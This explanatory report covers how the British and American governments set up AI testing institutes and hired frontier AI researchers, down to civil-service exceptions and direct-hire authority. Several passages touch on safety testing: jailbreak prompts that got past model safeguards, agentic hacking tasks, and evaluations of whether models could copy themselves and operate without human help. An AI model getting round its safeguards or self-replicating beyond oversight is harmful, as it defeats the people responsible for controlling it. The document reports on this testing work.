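# How the British and American governments have hired frontier AI researchers since 2023

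## Why governments began hiring AI researchers, and the bodies that did it

Since 2023 the British and American governments have competed with AI companies to hire scientists and engineers who can build and test frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Each government created a new unit to employ them. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). America's is a small centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement science and technical standards. Neither unit regulates AI companies. Their staff test models, study the risks and advise the rest of government. To do this well, some of them need to understand the models about as well as the companies' own researchers do.

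### What a frontier AI researcher does

Companies make a frontier model by training a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, on enormous amounts of text, code and images. Engineers do not program its abilities individually, so they find out what the finished model can do mostly by trying it. Rishi Sunak (2023), then British prime minister, said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that even the developers do not always fully understand what their models could become capable of.

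Inside a company, frontier researchers design training runs and invent better training methods. AISI and the US centre want the same people for a narrower job, evaluation, which means systematically testing what a model can do and how it might fail. To test whether a model could help somebody break into a computer network, for example, the researcher, usually with a security specialist, first writes tasks with checkable answers. The next step is to build software that lets the model run a command, read the result and try again. (A model with tools of this kind is called an agent.) The researcher runs each task many times, because a model can fail once and succeed on the next attempt, and reads the records to see where it got stuck. Other tests check the model's safeguards using "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. AISI ran both kinds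 of test on publicly available models in April 2024, and even basic jailbreaks worked, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

Bad testing tends to make a model look safer than it is, because clumsy tools or poor instructions cause it to fail tasks it could otherwise do. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) calls this the "evaluation-capability gap". It is probably the best reason to hire frontier researchers rather than competent programmers, who are much easier to find.

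### One researcher in a department of 1,500

In the spring of 2023 DSIT had almost nobody who could do this work. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor appointed that June to chair the government's new AI taskforce, wrote in its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) that the department had one frontier AI researcher among roughly 1,500 civil servants. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years' experience in the field and had paused his PhD to join in April. The report also quotes Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as saying that "there's no one in the government who could get it right".

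The figure covers only one department, then a few months old, and Hogarth was making the case for his own recruitment drive. Other parts of the state had AI expertise. The AI Security Institute, for example, describes its interim director, Adam Beaumont, as a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. But DSIT, the department that had to make policy on frontier AI, had almost no such expertise.

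Until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, few officials had any reason to think about large language models. By the time they did, companies had driven up pay for the people who understood them. In its second progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join the government. Besides money, researchers wanted the prestige of the leading AI organisations, the chance to learn there, and computing power. Industry had far more computing power than universities or the public sector, so researchers who wanted to experiment on the largest models had to work in industry.

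### The trouble with taking the companies' word

Sunak rejected the idea of leaving technical judgement to the AI companies, although they had the experts that governments were short of. He said governments should not rely on the companies "marking their own homework", because the only organisations testing the safety of AI were the ones developing it, and they were competing to build the best models quickest.

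DSIT's paper on the new institute argued in more detail that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies, with no common standard of quality, and that neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the results. Testers may also need secrets that a government will not share with a software company, for example to judge whether a model gives real help to somebody making a chemical weapon. And ministers were under pressure to legislate on a technology that, as Sunak admitted, they did not yet understand.

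Even an honest developer in a hurry will test mainly for the problems that its own staff think of.

Hiring researchers removes only part of a government's dependence on AI companies, though. It gives the government staff who can examine a company's results and say when a test was too easy, but they still need the company to give them access to its unreleased models. Companies in both countries give the government institutes this access voluntarily, and the British institute took no responsibility for decisions about release.

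### The bodies and their names

The British body's original job was to spend money on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, not to employ researchers. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, a press release of 24 April 2023, announced funding for what was then called the Foundation Model Taskforce. (A foundation model is a large model that can serve as the base for many applications.) The spending was meant to give Britain "sovereign" capabilities and help it adopt the technology widely. The plan included safety mainly as a way to make adoption possible.

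The emphasis shifted to safety with Hogarth's appointment. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, dated 18 June, made safety research a key focus for the months before an international AI safety summit that Britain was to host in the autumn. On 7 September the body became the Frontier AI Taskforce, with a mission to build a research team that could evaluate risk. In November, a little over six months after it began as a fund for adopting AI, it became the AI Safety Institute, a permanent organisation. Its first task, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, was to set up ways of testing powerful new models before their release. The two older missions, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening national capability, stayed in DSIT as policy functions.

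On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security". In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

The American centre has also been renamed. The Biden administration announced on 1 November 2023 that NIST would establish a US AI Safety Institute, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The Department of Commerce (2023) gave it the job of evaluating the most advanced models and developing standards for testing them, in support of an executive order on AI that President Biden had signed that week. Under President Trump it became the Center for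 AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change that the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". CAISI stayed inside NIST. According to the research-policy organisation SSTI, it was to be industry's main point of contact in government and to look for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

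According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", and federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence", or SI. CAISI therefore took its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its duties, as listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, are nearly word for word those of June 2025. Its place in government is less settled. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House, and in November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the centre as tiny and without a permanent leader.

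Two American hiring programmes were part of this effort, although neither is a research body. Biden's Executive Order 14110 also began the AI talent surge, a drive to hire AI staff across the federal government. In December 2025, the Trump administration launched US Tech Force, which brings technologists into agencies for limited terms.

| Name | Country | Period | What it is or was |
|---|---|---|---|
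| Foundation Model Taskforce | UK | April to September 2023 | £100 million programme for AI adoption and national capability, turning to safety research from June |
| Frontier AI Taskforce | UK | September to November 2023 | The same body, now building a research team |
| AI Safety Institute | UK | November 2023 to February 2025 | Permanent successor, for testing and research |
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | UK | Since February 2025 | The same institute, with a focus on security |
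| AI talent surge | US | October 2023 to January 2025 | Government-wide hiring drive |
| US AI Safety Institute | US | November 2023 to June 2025 | Testing and standards unit at NIST |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | US | June 2025 to September 2026 | The same unit, with revised duties |
| US Tech Force | US | Since December 2025 | Limited-term technology hiring across agencies |
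| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | US | Since September 2026 | The NIST unit under its present name |

### How an ordinary civil service hire works

Ministers promised the British taskforce the "agility and delegated authority" of the unit that had bought Covid vaccines. But it was part of DSIT and, in the words of its first progress report, "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". The hiring rules exist to stop people in power from giving public jobs to their friends. Britain began to dismantle patronage after the Northcote-Trevelyan report of 1854, and the United States after the Pendleton Act of 1883. Under the modern British rule of fair and open competition, a department advertises the job and appoints the best-qualified applicant. A similar principle governs most permanent posts in the US federal service.

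In either country, a manager who needs an engineer to build tests for AI agents has to grade the post before considering candidates. British grades run from administrative staff up to the senior civil service, while most white-collar posts in the American federal government sit on the 15-grade General Schedule. Grades reflect responsibility, and applicants often qualify for them through degrees and years of experience. AI companies, by contrast, base pay on the individual. Somebody like Rajkumar, with three years in the field and an unfinished PhD, may be the person a testing team needs and still look junior on a government scale.

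The grade sets the pay range, and new hires normally start at the bottom of it. If a company makes the candidate a better offer, the manager has little room to raise the government's offer and cannot add shares.

Next, the advert goes up for days or weeks on the Civil Service Jobs website in Britain or on USAJOBS in the United States. The people the manager most wants already have jobs and seldom read either site. A company would phone them, and the government manager can too, but only to suggest that they apply and wait.

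Ranking begins after the closing date, so early applicants have to wait for late ones. A British panel scores the applicants against published criteria and ranks them by merit, and the department makes its offer to the person at the top. In the American procedure, personnel specialists usually screen and rate the applications, give preference to eligible military veterans, and send the manager a list to choose from. A department also needs frontier researchers to help it hire more, because somebody has to be able to tell a very good one from one who only talks well. A department with one such researcher can barely fill an interview panel, and a personnel specialist who compares CVs with a list of required experience may reject the strongest applicant.

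The last step is to check the candidate's identity, work history and criminal record. Posts that need a security clearance require a further investigation, which can take months. Candidates generally cannot start until the required checks are complete, and they may have another offer open the whole time. For years, the US Office of Personnel Management gave federal agencies a target of 80 days from a manager's request to the recruit's first day. An AI company can interview a candidate and make an offer in the same week.

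Each step is defensible for an employer of hundreds of thousands of people, and the law in both countries lets managers skip some steps under certain conditions. The problem is that the steps run one after another, and a candidate who has no need to wait may go elsewhere.

### Three kinds of AI hire

Official announcements about "AI talent" often add together people who do quite different work and whom governments recruit from different markets.

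The frontier researchers described so far in this section are few, and a handful of very rich companies compete for them. General data and AI staff, such as data scientists, software engineers and product managers, put existing technology to use. They might build a tool to sort case files or answer questions from the public. Governments struggle to hire them too, as do banks and retailers, but there are far more of them. The AI talent surge and US Tech Force drew mainly on this larger group. AI policy staff write guidance, brief ministers and negotiate with companies and other governments. They have to understand test results but seldom run the tests.

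A government could therefore hire hundreds of "AI experts" and still have nobody able to check a company's evaluation of its newest model.

In practice, it is not always clear who counts as a frontier AI researcher. Testing teams also need specialists from other fields, and NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, which describes six teams (none of them hiring at the end of September 2026), mentions experts in cybersecurity and biological security alongside the engineers. One of the six, Partnerships, mostly writes guidelines and manages agreements with companies, which is closer to policy work. Hogarth's count of one frontier researcher at DSIT in June 2023 is also ambiguous. The taskforce's first report called Rajkumar a frontier AI researcher, but the institute's report of May 2024 gave his job as AI policy adviser to the secretary of state, so he was a frontier researcher by training but not by job.

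Later totals have the same weakness. AISI reported more than 30 "technical researchers" in May 2024 and has since reported more than 100 "technical staff". The second category excludes its policy, operations and strategy teams but may well include engineers who do no research. The institute has clearly grown a great deal, but the two figures don't measure how many frontier researchers it has gained.

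## Assembling the first research teams

Britain had one frontier AI researcher in DSIT in June 2023, and by February 2024 it had a team testing unreleased models. The American institute started later and didn't sign agreements for access to unreleased models until August 2024.

### A direct line to the prime minister

In May 2023, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he surprised them by turning the conversation to the risks of AI, and got each to agree to let the government test new models before release. The government did not yet have people to do the testing, and the taskforce that would do it was a month old.

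Ian Hogarth, who chaired the UK's Foundation Model Taskforce from June 2023, had founded the concert-listings company Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. The UK government announced that he would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Sarah Munby, the top official at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, confirmed to MPs that he took no salary (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023).

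The companies had agreed to "early or priority access", a vague promise that a small team in Downing Street then had to interpret. TIME reported that officials first asked for the models' weights, meaning all their adjustable numbers. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, and officials later conceded in private that asking had been a mistake. Under the eventual compromise, the government's testers questioned the models while they ran on the companies' computers. The companies kept no logs of the tests and did not make individual testers identify themselves, and the testers typed in nothing classified. For example, they could test whether a model could help somebody use a dangerous virus by asking it about a harmless one that required the same laboratory skills.

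By May 2024, the institute had already begun testing some models before release. That month, Research Professional News reported that MPs on the Commons science committee had praised the institute's "impressive and growing" team but expressed "major concern" that it could not get access to developers' future models.

Hogarth also promised recruits computing power. He wanted them to have the same resources for safety work as they would at a leading company. In September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce was getting its computing through Downing Street's data science team. The first researchers joined partly on the promise of a much larger machine, the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, which did not exist yet. That December the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told MPs to expect it the following summer.

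### The first recruits and the partners who filled the gaps

Hogarth first recruited academics who could join without giving up their careers. Yarin Gal, who ran a machine-learning group at Oxford, became research director and kept his university post. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, helped plan the research for the November summit. Other recruits came from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and non-profit safety groups such as Redwood Research.

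The taskforce brought in Ollie Ilott, a civil servant from the prime minister's private office, to run the organisation. Hogarth, who said he was still learning to "speak 'civil service'", gave Ilott and the other officials much of the credit for the speed of the first 11 weeks. An advisory board linked the researchers to the security services. Its members included the director of GCHQ, the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, an American researcher who soon took a job in the US government.

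The team was too small to write tests for biological weapons, hacking and runaway AI agents in the five months before the summit, so it worked with organisations that already had them or could build them quickly. ARC Evals, a non-profit, had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems for the ability to copy themselves and operate without human help. Trail of Bits, a security company, worked on the overlap between hacking and AI. The Frontier AI Taskforce had 11 partners by the end of October, and the institute had more than 20 by February 2024. Relying on partners was a sensible way to meet the deadline, although a contractor's expertise is less useful to a government than that of its own staff.

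Other senior recruits followed. Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's work on the governance of very advanced AI, joined in October 2023, as did Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI. Hogarth (2024) then announced two more research directors in *AI Safety Institute*: Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who would study AI's effects on society. By then, Krueger was returning to academic work, and the institute and Chowdhury had agreed to find "other ways of collaborating".

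Irving's arrival mattered for recruitment as well as for the work he would do. When Hogarth and Rajkumar were recruiting in July 2023, one candidate told them that they might find some good people but would probably never get "someone like Geoffrey Irving". Researchers like to work with people they admire, so one such appointment makes the next easier. Hogarth made use of this by inviting readers who wanted to work with Irving, Leung, Gal or Summerfield to apply.

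### Why Leung and Irving joined

The taskforce wrote in its second report that "we can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission". Leung and Irving have publicly explained what the mission meant to them.

Leung took a large pay cut to leave OpenAI. She told Perrigo, a TIME correspondent, that "a public interest body that is genuinely representing people", outside the companies building the models, should decide how to govern AI. She had worked on governance at OpenAI and written her doctorate on it, so she was not one of the machine-learning researchers Hogarth found hardest to hire. But she took charge of building the technical organisation and became its chief technology officer in May 2024.

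In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving gave two main reasons for joining the institute. He worried that safety research was "too slow relative to the rate of advancement in AI". If so, governments needed to know about the risks and be able to coordinate a response, because market forces pushed even well-meaning companies towards speed. He also thought that he could make more difference at the institute than at a company. All kinds of safety work were short of people, but the shortage was worse in technical work close to policy, especially among senior researchers. He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice.

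Irving had a more personal reason too. Safety research inside a company also helps it build more capable AI. He thought the benefits often outweighed this drawback, but found the arguments "uneasy to live in day to day", and he was relieved to do work he was confident was good overall.

He had doubts about the job because most of the institute's technical work was then testing, which other people were already doing. Before accepting, he asked what would be left for him, and somebody replied, "What do you think?" He filled a whiteboard with topics and decided there was plenty. By his account, he spent most of his time on "safety cases", structured arguments for why a given system is safe enough. A government that wants senior researchers may have to let them choose their problems, which is difficult under an ordinary civil service job description.

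Both accounts come from people who accepted government jobs, and Irving's ends with an invitation to apply, so neither is neutral evidence. Researchers who turned the government down could say more about how often the mission makes up for lower pay.

### Counting the British team

Hogarth chose an unusual measure of progress, the team's combined years of frontier AI experience. It rose from three in June 2023 to 50 in September, 150 at the end of October and 168 in January 2024. When the taskforce announced in October that it had "tripled the capacity" of its research team, it meant these years, not the number of people. The measure is flawed because a professor with 15 years in the field counts for as much as five people like Rajkumar, even if the professor is only on leave from a university.

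Records of actual headcounts are less complete. An undated written answer from the UK Parliament puts the number of researchers in the Frontier AI Taskforce at 14. The answer dates from autumn 2023, when the body had that name. In February 2024 Hogarth wrote that the institute had "onboarded 23 technical researchers", but the version on the AI Security Institute's *Third progress report* page gives the figure as 23 *new* researchers since October. The total was probably 23, because the researchers' combined experience rose by only 18 years from November to January. That would be less than a year for each of 23 newcomers, unless the people leaving took a lot of experience with them.

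Hogarth hoped for 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of 2024. The institute had just over 30 that May.

The researchers were a small minority of the officials working on AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bhatti, 2024), a minister's written answer from that February, put the combined staff of the institute and DSIT's AI policy directorate at roughly 200.

Two published figures for the AI Security Institute's total staff in 2026 differ widely. The institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, a job advert that closed on 6 April, gives "around 250 staff". Seven weeks later, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gave "roughly 100 employees". The institute is very unlikely to have lost 150 people in between. The newspaper probably took the institute's count of technical staff, which is over 100, as the total. The advert describes some of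 the non-technical staff, who handle recruitment, finance, buildings and personnel.

| Date | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | Frontier AI researchers in DSIT |
| Autumn 2023 | 14 | Researchers in the taskforce |
| February 2024 | 23 | Technical researchers, probably the total |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | Technical researchers |
| April 2026 | About 250 | All staff |
| May 2026 | Roughly 100 | "Employees", probably technical staff only |
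| November 2026 | Over 100 | Technical staff |

On this reading, AISI had about 250 people in 2026, and at least 100 of them did technical work.

### The American institute inside NIST

NIST had more to build on than DSIT. It had set measurement standards since 1901 and tested face-recognition software for years, and in January 2023 it had published a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. But it lacked people who had worked on frontier models.

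On 7 February 2024, Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, named Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director. Kelly, a White House economic adviser, had helped shape Biden's executive order on AI. Elham Tabassi, who had led NIST's work on the risk framework, became chief technology officer. The next day the department announced a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations to support the institute. The consortium did some of the same work as Hogarth's partner network, but its members included the companies whose models the institute would test.

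The institute chose Christiano to run those tests. He had led OpenAI's work on language model alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend, and had founded the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit where ARC Evals began. In March 2024, before the government had announced his appointment, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that some NIST employees and scientists were threatening to resign over the expected move. They objected to his links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety, and with longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in moral decisions. They feared these links would compromise the institute's objectivity, and complained that managers had rushed the appointment through without telling staff.

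The story relied on anonymous sources, and it is unclear how many people shared the objection. But the worry was reasonable. NIST cannot force companies to adopt most of its standards, so its influence depends on their trust in its neutrality, and Christiano had said publicly that he saw a substantial chance of AI causing a catastrophe.

Raimondo appointed him anyway, on 16 April, as head of AI safety, saying that she had picked the best people in their fields. Her department stressed his technical record, especially his early work on training models from human judgements of their answers, which companies later used to make chatbots such as ChatGPT helpful. His job was to design and run tests of frontier models, particularly for abilities that matter to national security, and few people were better qualified. The field was also so small that excluding people with strong prior views or connections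 would have ruled out most good candidates. Donelan had made a similar point in December 2023 when MPs asked about conflicts of interest at the British institute, repeating a saying that everyone who truly understood frontier AI could fit into "one train carriage".

The objection about process is harder to answer, because an agency that asks others to trust its procedures has a particular reason to follow them when it hires.

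The size of the American team is hard to establish because NIST published no running count like Hogarth's. Official announcements name only its leaders, two in early February 2024 and seven by mid-April, including Christiano. There seems to be no official total for January 2025, when Biden left office. By then the institute had enough testers to examine a version of Anthropic's Claude jointly with the British institute, but its budget was about a tenth as large, according to TIME. In May 2026, The New York Times still described the British institute as the larger of the two.

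### Close to the leader or inside an agency

In Britain, Hogarth's new taskforce reported to both the prime minister and a minister. The American institute was also new, but it was part of an agency more than a century old.

A unit close to the head of government can use the leader's authority. Sunak could ask three chief executives in person for access to their unreleased models and could assign an official from his own office to run the taskforce. The American institute got its first access agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, 14 months after he announced the promise of access for Britain. Britain's practical lead was only about six months, because the promise did not lead to tests of unreleased models until early 2024, but that is still a long time in this field.

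Closeness to decision-makers also helps with recruitment. The AI Security Institute's August 2026 advert for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* offers candidates "direct lines to No. 10". People who give up company pay to influence decisions, as Leung and Irving did, have good reason to care about that access.

The main argument for housing a new unit in an established agency is that the agency does not depend on one politician's interest. It also already has laboratories, lawyers and a personnel office, and companies may find it easier to share problems with a standards body than with a prime minister's personal project. But the new unit inherits the agency's customs and buildings, and TIME described NIST's as "moldy offices in Maryland and Colorado". Existing staff, who have a reputation to protect, may also resist outsiders who seem to threaten it.

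In practice, each government combined ties to its leader with a base in a department or agency. The taskforce's money and staff belonged to DSIT, and Kelly came to NIST directly from the White House. The British started faster, but they also had far more money, so their speed is weak evidence that it is better to place a team near the leader.

The British arrangement outlasted Sunak, who lost office in July 2024. In May 2026 Leung was advising his successor, Keir Starmer, on AI while still the institute's chief technology officer. She became its vice-chair that September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In *Our First Year*, written in November 2024, Ilott and Leung had welcomed a government plan to establish the institute in law, calling it a critical step towards the "power and independence" it needed, but two years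 later it was still part of DSIT.

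## Getting legal permission to hire quickly

Both governments could hire AI researchers faster under existing law. A British department can appoint someone for a limited time without advertising the job. An American agency usually has to advertise, but can then choose any qualified applicant without ranking the rest.

### The British exceptions

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires fair and open competition for civil service appointments, and the Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, decides what that means in practice. Under the Commission's *Recruitment Principles 2018*, an appointment that does not meet the requirement is unlawful unless an exception applies.

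Section 12 of the Act lets the Commission make exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them, or when they allow it to take part in a government employment scheme. There are ten, and a department that wants AI researchers could use any of these:

- Exception 1 covers temporary appointments of up to two years, where the need is too urgent or the job too short for a full competition.
- Exception 3 covers secondments, in which another employer lends a member of staff.
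- Exception 4 covers people with highly specialist skills.

A draft of Exception 4, quoted in Civil Service World's *Departments to get new freedoms on 'highly specialist' appointments*, covered skills "not readily available within the civil service", a description that fits AI research. But departments rarely use the exception in cases that go to the Civil Service Commission. It accounted for five of the 461 requests in the year to March 2025, according to the Commission's annual report (2025).

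AISI has relied on Exception 1 for its senior technical staff. One likely reason is that the department then has to show only that the need is urgent or short-lived, not that the recruit's skills are rare. Another may be Exception 10, which lets a department make temporary recruits permanent through a process the Commission has approved. Exception 10 covers people hired under Exception 1 but not those hired under Exception 4.

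Departments approve most exceptions themselves. They appointed 4,498 people by exception in the year to March 2025, about 7% of all recruits. But they need the Commission's approval in advance for any post at Pay Band 2 of the senior civil service (usually a director's job) or with a salary that high. They also need it to keep somebody for more than two years.

The salary rule is the one that affects AI engineers. The minimum salary for Pay Band 2 has been £100,000 since April 2025, according to the UK government's *Guidance on the Senior Civil Service Pay Award 2025/26*. A research engineer who manages nobody can earn that much, and the Commission must then approve the appointment as if the engineer were a director.

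### Permission before the candidate

A department making one of these appointments ordinarily finds its candidate first, then writes a business case explaining why existing staff could not do the job and why it could not hold an open competition. The Commission can approve the case, reject it or attach conditions, such as a shorter term. A team that wanted dozens of highly paid engineers had to submit a separate application for each one, while that engineer considered other offers.

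AISI took the problem to the Commission in 2024. As the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) tells it, DSIT, which was then AISI's parent department, argued that the team had to start work quickly on an urgent goal and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills. The Commission responded with a pilot of "class approvals". A class approval gives a department permission for a set number of appointments of a certain kind before it knows whom it will appoint. (A "bulk approval" covers several people whom the department has already named.)

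The Commission allowed AISI to use the approvals only for agreed types of role. AISI also had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on whom it had appointed. The first approvals covered a small number of people. Under what it called "earned autonomy", the Commission raised DSIT's allowance as AISI improved its procedures and reporting.

The Civil Service Commission makes some of this information public. Under its *Operational information transparency policy* (2025), it publishes individual exceptions at Pay Band 2 and above every month, and senior appointments under class and bulk approvals twice a year.

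The Commission had loosened its rules for a government priority before. *Civil service recruitment rules eased to help plug Brexit skills gaps* (Foster, 2017) reported that departments could bring in senior experts for up to three years, on salaries of up to £142,000, without open recruitment. AISI's case was new in that the Commission gave one small team permission in advance, then widened that permission as the team proved reliable.

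Other bodies soon had class approvals too. The Commission issued ten in the year to March 2025. One let the Ministry of Defence take in Australians for up to five years to learn how to build and run nuclear-powered submarines. Another let the Central Digital and Data Office, then part of the Cabinet Office, borrow digital specialists for up to two years each.

### Fifteen appointments, all for 24 months

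The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* for April to September 2025 has 33 names, and 15 of them are at AISI. All 15 are temporary appointments under Exception 1, and all are for 24 months. (Six of the entries carry the date 24 October, after the period had ended.)

Five of AISI's 15 job titles contain the word "research", and four are for software engineers or people who lead them. The others include the heads of testing and alignment, a data scientist and a chief information security officer. So AISI used the approvals to build a whole technical organisation, and only some of the recruits were frontier researchers.

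The remaining 18 people on the list were all secondees. Twelve were lawyers on loan to the competition regulator for five to eight months, and four were academics advising the Foreign Office. So AISI was the only body using class or bulk approvals to employ people directly at this pay level.

These figures understate AISI's use of exceptions because the list omits people below the pay threshold, people whose names the Commission withheld, and people who never started.

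Two freedom-of-information answers from the summer of 2024 give some detail on more junior appointments. DSIT's *Appointments by exception since 4 July 2024* (2024) reported 13 appointments in July and three in August. The department called this a typical number and said that many of its recent exceptions were for technical staff at AISI. A fortnight later, DSIT's *Appointments by exception between 19 August and 4 July 2024* (2024) listed the job titles. Its text gives a total of 14 appointments but its table has 15 rows, five of them for technical staff at AISI. Four of the five were senior executive officers, a middle-management grade, and the other was a step or so higher, at Grade 7.

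"Many" therefore meant about a third during those six weeks. The answers give grades but not salaries, so they do not show whether any of the five earned enough to need the Commission's approval. If they did not, DSIT could have appointed them on its own authority.

As well as hiring by exception, AISI advertised jobs openly. In January 2024, a government notice republished on the website Wired-Gov invited research scientists, engineers and team leaders to apply to the institute through Civil Service Jobs.

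### Direct hire and temporary posts in the United States

In the United States, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, can grant agencies direct-hire authority where there is a "severe shortage of candidates" or a "critical hiring need". According to OPM's *Direct Hire Authority*, an agency with this authority can appoint any qualified applicant without having to rate and rank the applications, give preference to military veterans or follow the "rule of three", under which a manager had to choose from the top three names.

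The agency still has to post the job on USAJOBS and check that the recruit meets the minimum qualifications. An American manager therefore can't just phone a researcher and appoint them, the way a British manager with a class approval more or less can. However, a direct hire can be permanent, although new staff normally serve a year's probation.

An agency that wants its own authority has to justify its request in writing, and OPM's guidance advises faxing the request to speed it up. For a shortage, OPM asks for evidence covering each occupation, grade and location, such as the number of unfilled posts, the quality of past applicants or the reasons candidates gave for declining offers. An agency may therefore have to try the slower hiring process and fail to fill its posts before it can get the authority.

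OPM spared agencies this work for AI posts. On 29 December 2023, to support Biden's executive order, it declared a critical hiring need across the government and authorised direct hire for AI posts from grade 9 to grade 15 of the General Schedule. The posts included computer scientists, computer engineers and IT specialists. The authority runs until the end of 2028 unless OPM ends it sooner. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but OPM has kept the authority on its list.

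OPM (2024) reported that the same decision increased the use of temporary AI posts in the "excepted service". This is the part of the federal workforce outside the competitive examining rules, and direct-hire authority does not apply to it. Agencies made these temporary appointments under Schedule A, a list of cases in which OPM considers ordinary examining impractical. In an emergency, one long-standing Schedule A provision lets an agency hire anybody able to do the work, for up to 60 days. This is much closer to the British Exception 1 than direct hire is.

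OPM also issued guidance on grading AI jobs and on hiring for skills instead of formal qualifications. This was meant to help people without a conventional academic background.

### One CAISI vacancy, from notice to appointment

An undated job notice from CAISI shows how much of the ordinary hiring process still applies under direct hire. The notice was for a "Member of Technical Staff", a title that AI companies use for their researchers and engineers. The job was in the Frontier Assessment team, which tests American and foreign AI systems and tracks the state of the technology.

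The notice appeared on the government's jobs site under direct-hire authority. The stated reason was that NIST had a severe shortage of candidates. OPM's government-wide direct-hire authority for AI is based on critical need, so NIST was probably using a separate authority.

Applicants sent a CV of no more than two pages, and NIST did not read any pages after the second. They also answered questions about their technical qualifications and wrote short answers to four more questions, which NIST did not score. They had to certify that they had not used ChatGPT or a similar model to write the short answers.

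NIST's personnel office then decided who met the minimum requirements. Every applicant needed IT-related experience showing attention to detail, customer service, oral communication and problem solving. For the lower of the two grades, they also needed a year of specialised experience equivalent to grade 12 of the General Schedule, such as carrying out AI research or building software systems. The higher grade required experience of leading technical teams and projects. Degrees did not count, which could help somebody with an unfinished PhD.

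NIST then departed from the ordinary process by passing every qualified applicant to the manager, with no scores and no preference for veterans. The manager could choose any of them. Only federal employees who had lost their jobs had priority, and they had to score at least 85 to claim it. NIST could also make further appointments from the same notice.

The person chosen had to pass a drug test and, within 30 days of starting, file a confidential report on their finances. NIST could extend the appointment to as long as four years without another competition.

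It could also impose a one-year trial period. Unusually, the job ends automatically after that year unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the employee "advances the public interest", so the agency could lose a good engineer because a manager forgot the paperwork.

| Route | What the manager can skip | What remains | Length of appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK temporary appointment (Exception 1) | Advert and ranking | Business case, plus Commission approval for high salaries | Up to two years without further approval |
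| UK class approval, as AISI used it | Advert, ranking and separate approval of each senior recruit | Agreed roles, interviews and reports to the Commission | 24 months |
| US direct hire | Rating, ranking and veterans' preference | Public notice, minimum qualifications and usually probation | Can be permanent; up to four years in the CAISI notice |

### How fast is fast enough?

The Commission wrote that the AI specialists AISI wanted were used to going from application to "onboarding" in about one week. It gave no source, and the figure is hard to believe for the whole process, because most people with a job have to give notice and several rounds of technical interviews can easily fill a week. A week is more plausible as the time between a first conversation and an offer at a company in a hurry.

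The federal target of 80 days is still more than 11 weeks, compared with the Commission's one week. The 80 days start earlier in the hiring process, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the government, but not enough to matter to a candidate with another offer.

The Commission did not say how long AISI takes to hire somebody under a class approval, the figure needed to judge whether the pilot worked. Jade Leung said in the Commission's article that the new process had enabled AISI "to compete successfully" for sought-after specialists. She and the Commission designed the process together, so both had reason to praise it. The growth of AISI's technical staff is consistent with her claim, but higher pay and a better reputation could also explain it.

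The legal shortcuts reduce the time a department spends on advertising, ranking and seeking permission, but a recruit who needs a security clearance still has to wait for it.

### The case for open competition

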